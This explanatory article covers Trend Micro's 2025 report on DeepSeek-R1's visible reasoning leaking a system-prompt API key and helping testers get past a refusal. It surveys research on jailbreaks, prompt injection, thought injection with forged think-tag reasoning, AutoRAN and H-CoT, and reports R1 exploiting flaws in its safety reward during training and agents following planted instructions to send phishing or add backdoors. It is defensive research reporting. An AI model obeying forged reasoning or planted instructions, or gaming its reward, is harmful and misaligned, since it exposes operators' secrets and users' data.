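# Trend Micro's 2025 tests of DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning

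## DeepSeek-R1 and its security reception in early 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that shows users its step-by-step reasoning before it answers. In March 2025 the security company Trend Micro reported that this reasoning had revealed a secret the final answer left out and had helped testers find a way around a refusal. The company advised anyone building a chatbot on R1 to remove the reasoning before users see it.

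Trend Micro published the report on its *Research, News, and Perspectives* page on 4 March, about six weeks after R1's release. By then the model already had a poor reputation among security researchers, mostly for reasons unrelated to its visible reasoning.

### How R1 answers, and how people attack it

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how it trained the model to produce visible reasoning, largely by reinforcement learning. The model made many attempts at problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and a scoring program rewarded those that ended in a correct result. Attempts also earned a reward for following the required format, which places the reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, called think tags. The text between the tags is the reasoning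 trace, or chain of thought.

Someone who runs a downloaded copy of R1 gets the reasoning trace and the answer as one piece of text and has to write software to separate them. DeepSeek also published smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation. Several of the early security tests used one of these smaller models rather than R1 itself.

Most people use a model like R1 through an application. The company or person who builds the application, called the operator, writes a system prompt with instructions that the model receives before the user's message, such as what tone to take or which topics to avoid. The model processes the system prompt, the user's message and any attached documents as one long text, with special markers between the parts. Its training alone determines whose instructions it prioritizes.

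Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, writing input that makes the model follow their instructions instead of the operator's or the user's. The input can come directly from the user or sit in an email or web page that the model reads while doing a task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls the indirect kind agent hijacking, since it typically targets models that can send messages or run programs. A jailbreak instead aims to make the model produce something it was trained to refuse. Trend Micro calls any such input a prompt attack.

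Attackers could exploit R1's think tags. In *DeepSh*t*, a report for the AI security company HiddenLayer, Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) put forged reasoning between think tags in their prompt. R1 treated this text as its own earlier reasoning and then output the claim that the sky is not blue. Hiding R1's reasoning from users would not stop this attack, because the forged text is part of the prompt.

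### Faults in DeepSeek's servers

The most serious exposure of real data in those weeks came from a DeepSeek database, not the model. On 29 January the cloud security company Wiz reported that it had found the database open to the internet with no password. Wiz found it within minutes by mapping about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses and following two unusual open ports. The database accepted commands from any browser. One table held more than a million log entries, going back to 6 January, with users' chats in plain text and API keys, the credentials that programs use to access a service. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database.

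News coverage, such as Fortune (2025), accurately presented the discovery as a data exposure at an AI company. The exposure resulted from an ordinary mistake in running servers and would not have affected an operator who ran R1 on its own machines. Wiz similarly argued that the immediate dangers of AI applications come from the infrastructure around them.

SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Security* reports that the security firm NSFocus counted three waves of denial-of-service attacks on DeepSeek's API between 25 and 27 January, and that DeepSeek blocked new registrations. It also reports that, at about the same time, Italy blocked DeepSeek's app to protect users' data and the governor of Texas banned it from government devices. Both measures targeted the app, and neither would keep a company from running the downloaded model on its own hardware.

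### Weak refusals

The most widely repeated figure was a 100% attack success rate, reported by Cisco researchers working with a team at the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. An automatic jailbreaking algorithm attacked R1 with each request and succeeded on all 50. The test cost less than $50. The researchers set the model to its least random mode so that others could reproduce the results, and people checked the software's judgments of whether the attacks had worked.

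Cisco's attack succeeded on all 50 requests, a small sample, but enough to make it very probable that the true success rate for requests of this kind is above 94%. Cisco counted the share of requests for which its algorithm found a jailbreak, so the result does not mean that R1 complies with every harmful request put to it plainly. Some accounts omit the search for jailbreaks. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes the test as 50 harmful prompts, none of which R1 blocked. It also notes that two other firms, Adversa AI and Chatterbox Labs, found significant weaknesses.

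R1 was also less of an outlier than the headline suggested. Cisco's text compared R1 with OpenAI's o1, which blocked most of the attacks, but commenters on the post pointed to the chart, where Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4o did not do much better than R1. One commenter put the attack success rate for ChatGPT at 86%. Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods may have compromised the model's safety, but its test could not establish this because it compared finished models without varying the training.

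Other testers reached similar conclusions but measured less. HiddenLayer found that a two-year-old jailbreak, which more recent models largely resist, still worked on R1, and it advised against using the model in any live product for now. In *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, describes three methods it had already tried on other models. One starts with a harmless question about a topic's history and moves in small steps towards forbidden detail, often in fewer than five exchanges. All three worked on R1, producing phishing emails and code for recording a victim's keystrokes. Unit 42 reported high success rates but gave no numbers.

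Unit 42 had tested a distilled model and assumed that DeepSeek's web version would behave the same way. Results in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) give this some support for the models themselves. In that study, 810 jailbreak prompts had a success rate of 73.9% against the full R1 and 74.6% against a distilled version with 70 billion parameters. However, DeepSeek's paper describes a "risk control system" in its official service that checks each question and response against a list of safety standards. A downloaded copy lacks this check, so results depend on whether testers used the service or the bare model.

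Cisco, HiddenLayer and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against the weaknesses they described, and they recommend it in their posts. Their commercial interest is a reason to look closely at their framing and at Unit 42's missing numbers, but a weaker reason to doubt the central finding, because academic groups found it too. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's language models held up well against direct harmful requests but became brittle once an attacker disguised the requests. Zhou and colleagues, whose work Cisco partly funded, found a wide gap between R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. When the prompts asked for help with cyberattacks, R1 responded safely 7.4% of the time and o3-mini 80.9%. Prompt injections succeeded against R1 in 40.2% of cases, compared with 15.5% for o3-mini. But jailbreaks also succeeded against o3-mini, in 56.6%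 of cases.

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), Marjanović and colleagues found R1's weakness unsurprising for a model without extensive safety training. They saw some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model without built-in reasoning, and they showed that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on two smaller models from Google and Meta. DeepSeek's paper does describe some safety training. The company collected 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and used them to train a second model that scored R1's reasoning and answers. But it used scores of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek kept that phase short because R1 began to exploit flaws in the scoring when the phase ran longer.

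### Risks in the visible reasoning

A system prompt can leak without being exposed in a reasoning trace. Wallarm, an API security company, announced on 1 February that it had jailbroken DeepSeek's chatbot and extracted its full system prompt. It published the prompt but withheld the method, and said DeepSeek had fixed the flaw after learning of it. Wallarm's account does not connect the leak to visible reasoning.

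The text is also harmless, since it tells the assistant to be helpful, honest and concise and contains no passwords or internal data. Without the method, outsiders cannot repeat the extraction or rule out that the model invented some of the wording. Wallarm's other claim, that the jailbroken chatbot's mentions of OpenAI models hint at how DeepSeek trained it, calls for even more caution because models' statements about their own origins are unreliable. HiddenLayer's team noted that R1 sometimes named Microsoft as its maker.

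In HiddenLayer's report, Martin and colleagues warned, almost five weeks before Trend Micro, that visible reasoning could expose sensitive prompts, an application's internal logic or even training data. They did not measure how often this happens, but they showed a related case in which the trace revealed what the answer withheld. R1 discussed the events at Tiananmen Square in its trace and then declined to answer the question.

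Zhou and colleagues measured the pattern for harmful content. They gave R1 harmful requests from four test sets, extracted the reasoning trace between the think tags, and had GPT-4o judge it and the final answer by the same criteria.

| What the prompts contained | Final answers judged safe | Reasoning traces judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that break regulations or company policies | 51.6% | 48.5% |
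| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Attempts to misuse a tool that runs code | 49.6% | 38.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 33.2% | 18.9% |

The traces did worse than the final answers on every test. In the more serious cases, R1 worked through ways of carrying out the request, identified it as illegal only at the end, and then refused. One trace discussed how to break into the United Nations' networks before R1 politely declined in its answer. In milder cases, R1 identified the problem early and looked for a harmless way to help, mentioning related but fairly innocent information. The judge could mark both kinds of trace unsafe, so the gap between traces and answers overstates how much usable harmful material the traces added. That gap is also much smaller than the one between R1 and o3-mini on cyberattack requests. In early 2025, someone seeking harmful content from R1 could usually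 get it from the final answer alone.

These results concern harmful content rather than an operator's secrets. But they show that R1's trace and its answer can disclose different things, and a filter that checks only the answer will miss the difference.

### Tests of later DeepSeek models

DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and has since replaced it with newer models. The first improvements in jailbreak resistance were modest. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested 96 jailbreak prompts, which scored 39.6% against the updated model, R1-0528, 25.0% against the reasoning mode of its successor, V3.1, and 6.2% against OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

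CAISI found a much larger gap that September. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow planted instructions, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. The US Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance in AI, which is a reason to examine its setup. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran the downloaded models itself, without DeepSeek's own risk control system.

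Later tests suggest that this choice does not fully account for the weakness. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, working for the research organization FAR.AI, attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the company's official interface in May 2026 (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every direct harmful request but complied 98 to 100% of the time under three simple jailbreak methods. One of these was a publicly available prompt written for an earlier DeepSeek model. CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in the same period but published results only on capability and cost. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) indicates that open-weight models can do better, since none of the publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried on that Chinese model succeeded.

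DeepSeek has said little in public about any of this. It did not immediately respond when Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) covered an evaluation of its V4.1 Flash model by the Chinese group Fangcun AI. The evaluation found better safety controls than in earlier V4 models but still some serious gaps. DeepSeek has, however, begun to pay for outside testing. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but could not edit, found the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than its predecessor. Jailbreaks that adapt to the model's replies still cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Additional guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points, but anyone who downloads the model has to supply their own.

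## How secrets from the system prompt reach the visible reasoning

Trent Holmes and Willem Gooderham wrote Trend Micro's report, the first in a series on AI models. They tested the full 671-billion-parameter R1 rather than a smaller distilled model. They wrote some of their prompts by hand and took others from garak, an open-source NVIDIA program that automatically sends attacks to a model.

Trend Micro sorted the attacks by technique and objective. The two techniques were prompt injection and jailbreaking. The six objectives were stealing sensitive data, stealing the model, producing toxic text, producing output that is unsafe for other programs to use, making up software packages, and jailbreaking, which Trend Micro counted as both a technique and an objective.

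Trend Micro reported only tests and did not report any attacks in real use. Some headlines suggested otherwise, such as Cyber Security News' *DeepSeek-R1 Prompts Exploited to Create Sophisticated Malware & Phishing Pages* and GBHackers' *DeepSeek-R1 Prompts Abused to Generate Advanced Malware and Phishing Sites*. The Cyber Security News article itself describes only Trend Micro's tests.

### The leaked API key

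In one example from the report, the system prompt contained an API key and an instruction not to disclose it, a defence known as prompt hardening. A user then asked a question that did not mention the key. R1 searched its context for anything relevant and found a specification of the API, which describes how programs should address the service. It used this to draft an HTTP request, the message a program would send to get the information. The request needed the key, so R1 included it in the draft, between the think tags, but left it out of the final answer.

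A user who could see the reasoning trace would have had the key without trying to get it, while anyone checking only the answer would have concluded that the instruction had worked. This is a hidden leak, in which protected information appears in the trace but not in the final answer. The damage depends on the secret. An API key may let a stranger use a service at the operator's expense, and Trend Micro notes that an agent's system prompt can reveal which tools the agent has.

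Trend Micro recommends that operators never put sensitive information in a system prompt. It also recommends trace filtering, which means removing the text between the think tags before a response reaches the user. The first remedy is more thorough. If the operator's software holds an API key and adds it after the model drafts the request, the model can't leak the key in either the trace or the answer.

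One example shows that such a leak can happen, but not how common it is or whether it happens in other models. Later experiments provide fairly good evidence on both questions, though mostly with personal data instead of API keys.

### How often traces repeat private data

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models as personal assistants. They invented 20 people, each with 26 pieces of information such as age, address and medication, and put one person's profile in each system prompt. The model had to decide whether to share one item in a given situation, such as the person's age when booking a restaurant table. With eight situations, this made 4,160 prompts. In the system prompt, the researchers also told the model not to reveal unnecessary data in either the trace or the answer, and gave it placeholders to use in its reasoning instead of real values.

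R1 used private data in 49.46% of its traces and a placeholder in only 5.37%. Its answers revealed much less, and in 95% of cases they contained nothing that should have been withheld. Four distilled versions of R1 did slightly worse, with private data in 51 to 54% of traces and placeholders in at most 0.5%.

The 49.46% includes traces about data that the assistant was allowed to share, and the model was told only that it "can" use placeholders, so the figure is not a rate of hidden leaks. Even so, R1 clearly handled data differently in its trace and its answer, although it was asked to be discreet in both.

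To find out why, Green and colleagues labelled 100 trace leaks from several models by hand. In 74.8% of cases the model simply recalled a single item, and in another 16.5% it recalled several. A model asked for a user's age, for instance, would begin its trace with the age and then consider whether to share it. Leaks in the answers had more varied causes, but most often the model misjudged what the situation called for. In Trend Micro's example, R1 likewise wrote down the key in its trace because it was working with it. A model can therefore get better at judging what to tell people and still leak just as much in its reasoning.

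Training can reduce this leakage to some extent. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) reports that six models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, leaked less in their traces after they were trained to follow instructions there. An operator using an unmodified model does not have this protection.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, November 2026) comes closest to Trend Micro's situation because it concerns information the operator must protect from the user. Otroshi Shahreza tested models at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland. Each system prompt set up an assistant for an organization such as a hospital or tax office, and included invented records of three people and a strict rule against giving anyone another person's data. The user, logged in as one of the three, made 630 short requests in six languages for protected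 data. Some requests were direct, while in others the user asked the model to correct a false value or translate a record.

The table shows the share of complete replies that leaked protected data when the models reasoned before answering. The last column is the share with a leak in either place. In the published figures, the first two columns sometimes add up to one or two percentage points less than the last.

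| Model | Leak in the final answer | Hidden leak | Leak in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 87% |
| Apertus 70B | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% | 89% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% |

Hidden leaks occurred in 3 to 49% of replies, in all four model families. Olmo 3.1 32B Think would look almost perfectly safe judged by its answers alone, but half of its replies exposed a record. A low rate of hidden leaks doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe. Apertus 8B had few because it usually exposed the data in its answer as well.

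Otroshi Shahreza also added the instruction "Do not repeat any personal data in your reasoning either" to the system prompt. The instruction did not significantly reduce hidden leaks in any of the seven models tested with it, and for Olmo 3 7B Think the rate rose from 13% to 17%. This agrees with what Green and colleagues found and suggests that prompt hardening does little to prevent leaks in the reasoning trace.

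The study included no DeepSeek model, and most of its requests were aimed at the protected data, unlike the innocent question in Trend Micro's example. Otroshi Shahreza also tried some unrelated questions, about opening hours and the deadline for a form. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated someone else's record in 32% of its replies about the deadline, but the other models did so in at most 7%. In Trend Micro's test, R1 could use the key to answer the question. The secrets most at risk are probably those a model needs for its ordinary work.

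Two other studies of leaks in AI agents indicate how many leaks would be missed by checking only the answers. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), 11.0% of 4,000 cases leaked only in the trace, about 10% leaked only in the answer, and most leaked in both. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports 629 runs that leaked, 20.8% of them only in the trace. Leaks found only in the trace are common, but in both studies most leaks appeared in the answer.

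### The effect of longer reasoning

A reasoning model can write thousands of words before it answers, which gives a secret more chances to appear. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, express this as a formula. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that each token has a probability of at least p of revealing the secret, whatever the model has written before it. The chance that one token is safe is then at most 1 − p, and the chance that all L tokens in a trace are safe is at most (1 − p)^L. The probability of at least one leak is therefore at least

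1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is 0.0001 per token, this gives a risk of about 1% for a trace of 100 tokens, 9.5% for 1,000 tokens and 80% for 16,000 tokens.

The calculation assumes that each token carries a risk of at least p, which is doubtful for real traces. A model may write down a key when it drafts a request and spend the rest of the trace on something else. Many tokens then carry no risk, so p is zero and the formula gives a lower bound of zero. Without the assumption, it remains true only that continuing a trace cannot reduce the chance that the secret appears somewhere in it.

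Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of reasoning length on 12 open-weight models with roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters, including distilled versions of R1 but not the full model. They cut the reasoning off at a set number of tokens, or added "Wait" if a model stopped sooner. To test for leaked secrets, they used 570 attacks from Tensor Trust, an online game about extracting a password from a model's instructions. In one attack, the system prompt gives the model the role of a bank's security robot, and the attacker asks it to convert its instructions into Python code.

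Longer reasoning helped most models keep the secret out of their final answers, but it made their traces more likely to reveal it. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, kept the secret out of its final answers about 60% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 80% with 16,000. For a distilled R1 with 14 billion parameters, the share of attacks in which the trace did not reveal the secret fell by roughly 60% as the reasoning grew longer.

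Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast for prompt injection, using instructions planted in a document. The same distilled R1 ignored about 90% of these instructions in its traces when it reasoned for 100 tokens, but fewer than 20% when it reasoned for 16,000. They consider this less serious in practice, since someone who plants instructions usually wants to change the final output. A secret, however, is exposed as soon as it appears anywhere the attacker can read it.

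Green and colleagues found the same split between reasoning and answers with personal data. When they extended the reasoning of three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens, private data appeared in the traces an average of 12.35 percentage points more often, while the answers became 9.85 points more private. The extra reasoning seems to have made the models more cautious about sharing private data, but they went over that data again as they reasoned.

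Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, found that leakage does not always keep growing as reasoning gets longer. They gave models invented personal details, then asked for those details under different limits on reasoning length. Leakage from the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 rose by 6.7 points once the model was allowed to reason, then stayed about the same between 138 and 1,035 tokens. Leakage also levelled off in most of the other models. The exception was OpenAI's o3, where it rose from almost nothing to 53%, partly because the shorter limits cut off its responses. A plateau would be consistent with models recalling private data early in the trace, though these traces were far shorter than the longest ones Wu and colleagues tested.

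The best-known figure from that study is less informative about visible reasoning. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised average leakage across six models from 52.3% to 86.3%, and from 37.5% to 77.0% for the distilled R1. But Ahrend and colleagues counted leaks in the trace and the answer together, and both the step-by-step prompts and the plain ones asked for the data directly. Some of the increase could also be due to wording, because the step-by-step prompts demanded the item as a final answer, while the plain ones asked for any details relevant to an imaginary study.

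### How well trace filtering works

Trace filtering would have stopped the leak in Trend Micro's example, but it depends on the model keeping its reasoning between the think tags, which R1 does not always do. Green and colleagues found reasoning in the final answer in 6.0% of R1's outputs. In one case, R1 correctly refused to give a user's age for a restaurant booking, then resumed reasoning after the closing tag and wrote that the user was 41. A filter that deletes only the text between the tags would have missed this. The researchers identified stray reasoning by typical opening phrases such as "Okay," and only some of it would contain private data, so filtering would fail to protect a secret in fewer than 6.0% of outputs.

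An attacker can also try to make the model repeat its trace in the answer. The trace stays in context while the model writes the answer, so Green and colleagues added an instruction to repeat any text that began with one of those opening phrases. In an average of 24.7% of cases, this revealed at least one private item that a similar attack on the system prompt did not. Even the traces that some companies hide can sometimes be recovered. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports 62 distinct API keys among the real secrets in reasoning recovered from sessions that users had posted online.

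Secrets can also leak through earlier traces that some applications keep in the conversation history. Otroshi Shahreza took conversations with a hidden leak, removed the protected record from the system prompt, and asked the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, while the other models almost never did. An operator who hides the trace from users should also delete it from the history, unless the model needs it later.

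Filtering also comes too late if an agent acts while it is still reasoning, because deleting the trace does not undo a tool call. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models call imitation tools from within their traces. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning resisted all the planted instructions to make unsafe calls when it had 100 tokens for reasoning, but only about 87% when it had 8,000.

An operator could remove only the private data from the trace instead of deleting all of it. Green and colleagues tried this by pausing each model after its reasoning, replacing private data with placeholders, and then letting it answer. Across eight models, this made the answers slightly more private but reduced their usefulness, measured by how often the models shared what they should, by 8.13 points on average. But R1's usefulness score rose from 0.61 to 0.66 and its privacy score did not change, apparently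 because R1 relies more on the system prompt than on its trace for private details. Ordinary trace filtering avoids this loss of usefulness because the software deletes the trace after the model has written its answer.

Private data is also hard to detect, especially in R1's output. Ahrend and colleagues compared several automatic detectors, using a score with a maximum of 1 that gave the most weight to sensitive items such as credit card numbers. The best detector for the distilled R1 was a simple set of patterns, which scored only 0.637. Anthropic's Claude Opus scored above 0.99 on the output of two other models but 0.256 on R1's. Deleting R1's entire trace is therefore safer than trying to remove the private data from it.

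Filtering the reasoning trace cannot protect secrets that the answer reveals. When Otroshi Shahreza's simulated user stated a wrong value and asked for a correction, Apertus 8B, with reasoning switched off, disclosed the protected record in 96% of cases. A refusal can also reveal a secret. When the user asked whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who did not.

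This makes keeping secrets out of the system prompt the more important of Trend Micro's two remedies. This is usually easy with an API key. A hospital's assistant does need some patient records, but the software around the model can check who has logged in and load only the records that person is allowed to see.

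## Whether visible reasoning makes attacks easier

Trend Micro also found that R1's visible reasoning can help someone get past its refusals, because the trace shows how the model decides what to refuse. Keeping secrets out of the system prompt does not prevent this kind of attack.

### The impersonation example

Trend Micro's testers asked R1 directly for something that involved impersonation, and R1 refused. They then asked about its rules in general and about impersonation in particular. R1's trace included some exceptions, which the testers used to write a new prompt that got past the refusal.

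An attacker who sees a reasoning trace can learn which rule the request broke and what would have made it acceptable, while a bare refusal shows only that the attempt failed. Suppose that exactly one of 20 plausible disguises for a request would work. An attacker who tries them in random order needs 10.5 attempts on average, but only 1.5 if the trace narrows the choice to two. This reduction would matter most where failed attempts carry a penalty, for instance if the operator suspends users after a few refused requests.

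Trend Micro's example shows that this can happen, but one example cannot establish how often. The company does not report how many attempts its testers made or how often such exceptions are usable. It also reports no trial in which the testers read only R1's final answers, which might have mentioned the exceptions too. The new prompt also used payload splitting, a known technique that divides a request into parts, which may have contributed to the result.

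The rule against impersonation appeared to come from R1's training rather than a system prompt. Since anyone can download R1, an attacker could question a private copy, read its trace, and use the resulting prompt on an application that hides the trace. Filtering the trace is more useful for protecting rules an operator wrote, because a downloaded copy does not contain them.

### The garak comparison

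Trend Micro also used garak to compare how often attacks with different objectives succeeded. R1 was more vulnerable to attacks aimed at insecure output and data theft than to those aimed at toxic text, jailbreaking, model theft or made-up software packages. The text of the post gives no percentages.

Trend Micro is inconsistent about why the two success rates were higher. In the post's opening summary, it says this was "due to the CoT exposure", where CoT means chain of thought. In the body, it only suspects that the think tags may have had an influence, and says that confirming this would take further research, which it planned to share. The test supports only the suspicion, because Trend Micro reports no run with the reasoning trace hidden, and some kinds of attack succeed more often than others even against models that have no trace.

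It is also unclear how seeing the trace would have helped, because most of garak's attacks are prepared prompts that do not change in response to what the model writes. Another possible explanation is that garak scored the trace along with the answer. An API key or unsafe code in the trace would then count as a successful attack even if the final answer contained neither, which could raise the scores for data theft and insecure output in particular.

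Garak's documentation describes a setting that deletes the text between two chosen markers before scoring, but it is off by default. The example in NVIDIA's *Getting Started with Auditor and Docker* switches it on for a distilled version of R1. Trend Micro does not say whether it removed the reasoning trace before scoring.

### R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3

In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) used garak to test three pairs of models, including R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each pair consisted of a reasoning model and a similar model without built-in reasoning. The researchers ran 35 probes (sets of related attack prompts) and sampled each probe three times per model. On average, the attacks succeeded 34.94% of the time against R1 and 39.14% against V3.

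| Type of attack | Probes | Success against V3 | Success against R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 26.0% | 26.2% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 89.5% | 64.2% |
| Cross-site scripting (code that would run in a web browser) | 4 | 37.2% | 0.0% |
| Control codes that can hijack a terminal | 2 | 59.2% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial suffix (a string added to the end of a request) | 1 | 0.0% | 47.4% |
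| Tree of attacks (jailbreaks generated automatically in several steps) | 1 | 3.7% | 81.5% |

R1's better average depends on the mix of probes. Almost half were role-play jailbreaks, on which the two models tied, and R1 gained most of its advantage on malware and cross-site scripting. If each of the seven types counted equally, R1 would do worse than V3, at 46.7% against V3's 38.2%.

The evidence for R1's most striking weakness, to the tree of attacks, comes from a single probe. The percentages correspond to 22 successes out of 27 for R1 and 1 out of 27 for V3, so the sample was probably small, although the gap is too wide to be due to chance. In the pair based on Meta's Llama, the tree of attacks succeeded less often against the reasoning model (25.9%) than against the other model (48.1%), so the weakness is not common to all reasoning models.

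These results weaken Trend Micro's suspicion about the think tags. V3 writes no reasoning trace, yet its results were just as uneven. It often produced malware and harmful control codes, which other programs could run, but mostly resisted the role-play jailbreaks. R1's score of zero on cross-site scripting, a standard example of insecure output, suggests that Trend Micro's ranking depended on its choice of probes, which the post does not list.

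The study can't settle whether visible reasoning helps attackers because it compares a reasoning model (R1) with a non-reasoning one (V3), rather than visible reasoning with hidden reasoning. The two models were also trained differently. Krishna and colleagues write that Trend Micro's testers injected manipulative instructions into R1's reasoning, whereas according to Trend Micro's post, they read the reasoning and then wrote new prompts.

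### The same attack with the trace hidden

*AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the missing comparison. It automates roughly what Trend Micro's testers did by hand. A small model with few safety restrictions disguises a harmful request, reads the target's response and revises the prompt, up to ten times. If the target refuses but shows its reasoning, the attacking model looks for the concern behind the refusal and adds a justification that addresses it.

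Liang and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then repeated the test with the models' reasoning hidden. They used three collections of harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge the results.

| Requests | Target | Success, reasoning shown | Success, reasoning hidden | Average queries, shown | Average queries, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (50) | o4-mini | 100.0% | 96.0% | 1.70 | 1.86 |
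| AdvBench (50) | Claude 3.7 | 96.0% | 92.0% | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| StrongReject (54) | o4-mini | 96.3% | 94.4% | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| StrongReject (54) | Claude 3.7 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 1.56 | 1.76 |
| HarmBench (50) | o4-mini | 100.0% | 96.0% | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| HarmBench (50) | Claude 3.7 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 1.76 | 1.98 |

Hiding the reasoning lowered the success rate in all six comparisons and made the attacks take 5 to 15% more queries. Each drop was only one to three requests, so none means much by itself. Across all six comparisons, the percentages work out to 297 successes in 308 requests with the reasoning shown and 285 with it hidden. Visible reasoning seems to have helped the attacks a little, but much less than Liang and colleagues suggest when they call transparency "a critical and exploitable attack surface".

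The target's visible reasoning had little chance to help the attacking model because most attacks succeeded on the first attempt, before the attacking model had read any of it. Against o4-mini, 31 of the 50 HarmBench requests worked on the first attempt. Visible reasoning might help more against a model that withstands the first few attempts. DeepSeek's models did not hold out that long when Cisco attacked R1 and when Struppek and colleagues attacked V4-Pro.

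The high success rates may not carry over to other set-ups. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran AutoRAN on 100 HarmBench requests with a different judging method and measured a 47% success rate against o4-mini. They did not repeat the comparison with hidden reasoning.

### Imitating a model's reasoning

Attackers can also copy the style of a model's reasoning. In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added imitations of displayed reasoning to harmful requests, which led models to start on the task instead of considering whether to refuse it. They published the attack in February 2025, shortly before Trend Micro's report.

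Kuo and colleagues used 50 requests for criminal methods, presented as teaching material. They report that the refusal rate of OpenAI's o1 fell from about 98% to under 2%, but add that the lower figure applies only in some cases. In their detailed results, the attack succeeded against o1 94.6% of the time overall, compared with 0.8% for the unmodified requests.

Even without the attack, R1 refused only about 20% of the requests. The attack reduced this to 4% and raised the success rate from 79.2% to 96.8%. Kuo and colleagues also found that DeepSeek's chatbot often displayed a harmful answer and then replaced it with a refusal, so a user could copy the answer and its trace before they disappeared.

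The o1 result suggests that displayed reasoning helps attackers. Two other jailbreaks that did not use it succeeded against o1 only 1.0% and 32.0% of the time. Kuo and colleagues describe the displayed reasoning as summarized, so the attack did not need a full trace.

But the target model does not have to display its reasoning. Kuo and colleagues used the text they had derived from o1 against o3-mini, through an interface that showed no reasoning, and succeeded 98.0% of the time. *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (2025) reports that the same method also had a high success rate against GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason before they answer. Some of the effect must therefore come from the way the prompts are written. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the method worked less well on some later models, succeeding 60 to 66% of the time against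 three of them and 11% of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet.

*I Think, Therefore I Attack*, a November 2026 study from the University of Texas at Austin, gives a clearer idea of how much imitating a model's reasoning matters. It tested thought injection, in which an attacker gives a model text that resembles the model's own reasoning. In the first experiment, the system prompt contained 150 invented customer records and a rule against sharing them. Three open-weight models refused every plain request for the records, but they leaked protected data in 8.6% to 11.7% of runs when the researchers added short passages of fake reasoning.

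These passages were not written in the style of any particular model. Putting think tags around them raised the leak rate from 3.8% to 13.4% for GLM-5.3-Flash and from 9.8% to 13.5% for Qwen3.8-27B, but made no clear difference for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

In the second experiment, the researchers planted instructions in a business document and asked an AI agent to summarize it. The instructions told the agent to open a connection that would expose secret files, or to add a backdoor to a software project. When the researchers wrote them as an ordinary prompt injection, the agents never followed them in 400 runs. The researchers then rewrote the instructions in the style of the target's own reasoning and put them between think tags. MiniMax-M2.5 opened the connection in 42% of runs and added the backdoor in 50%. Without the tags, the rates fell to 8% and 10%.

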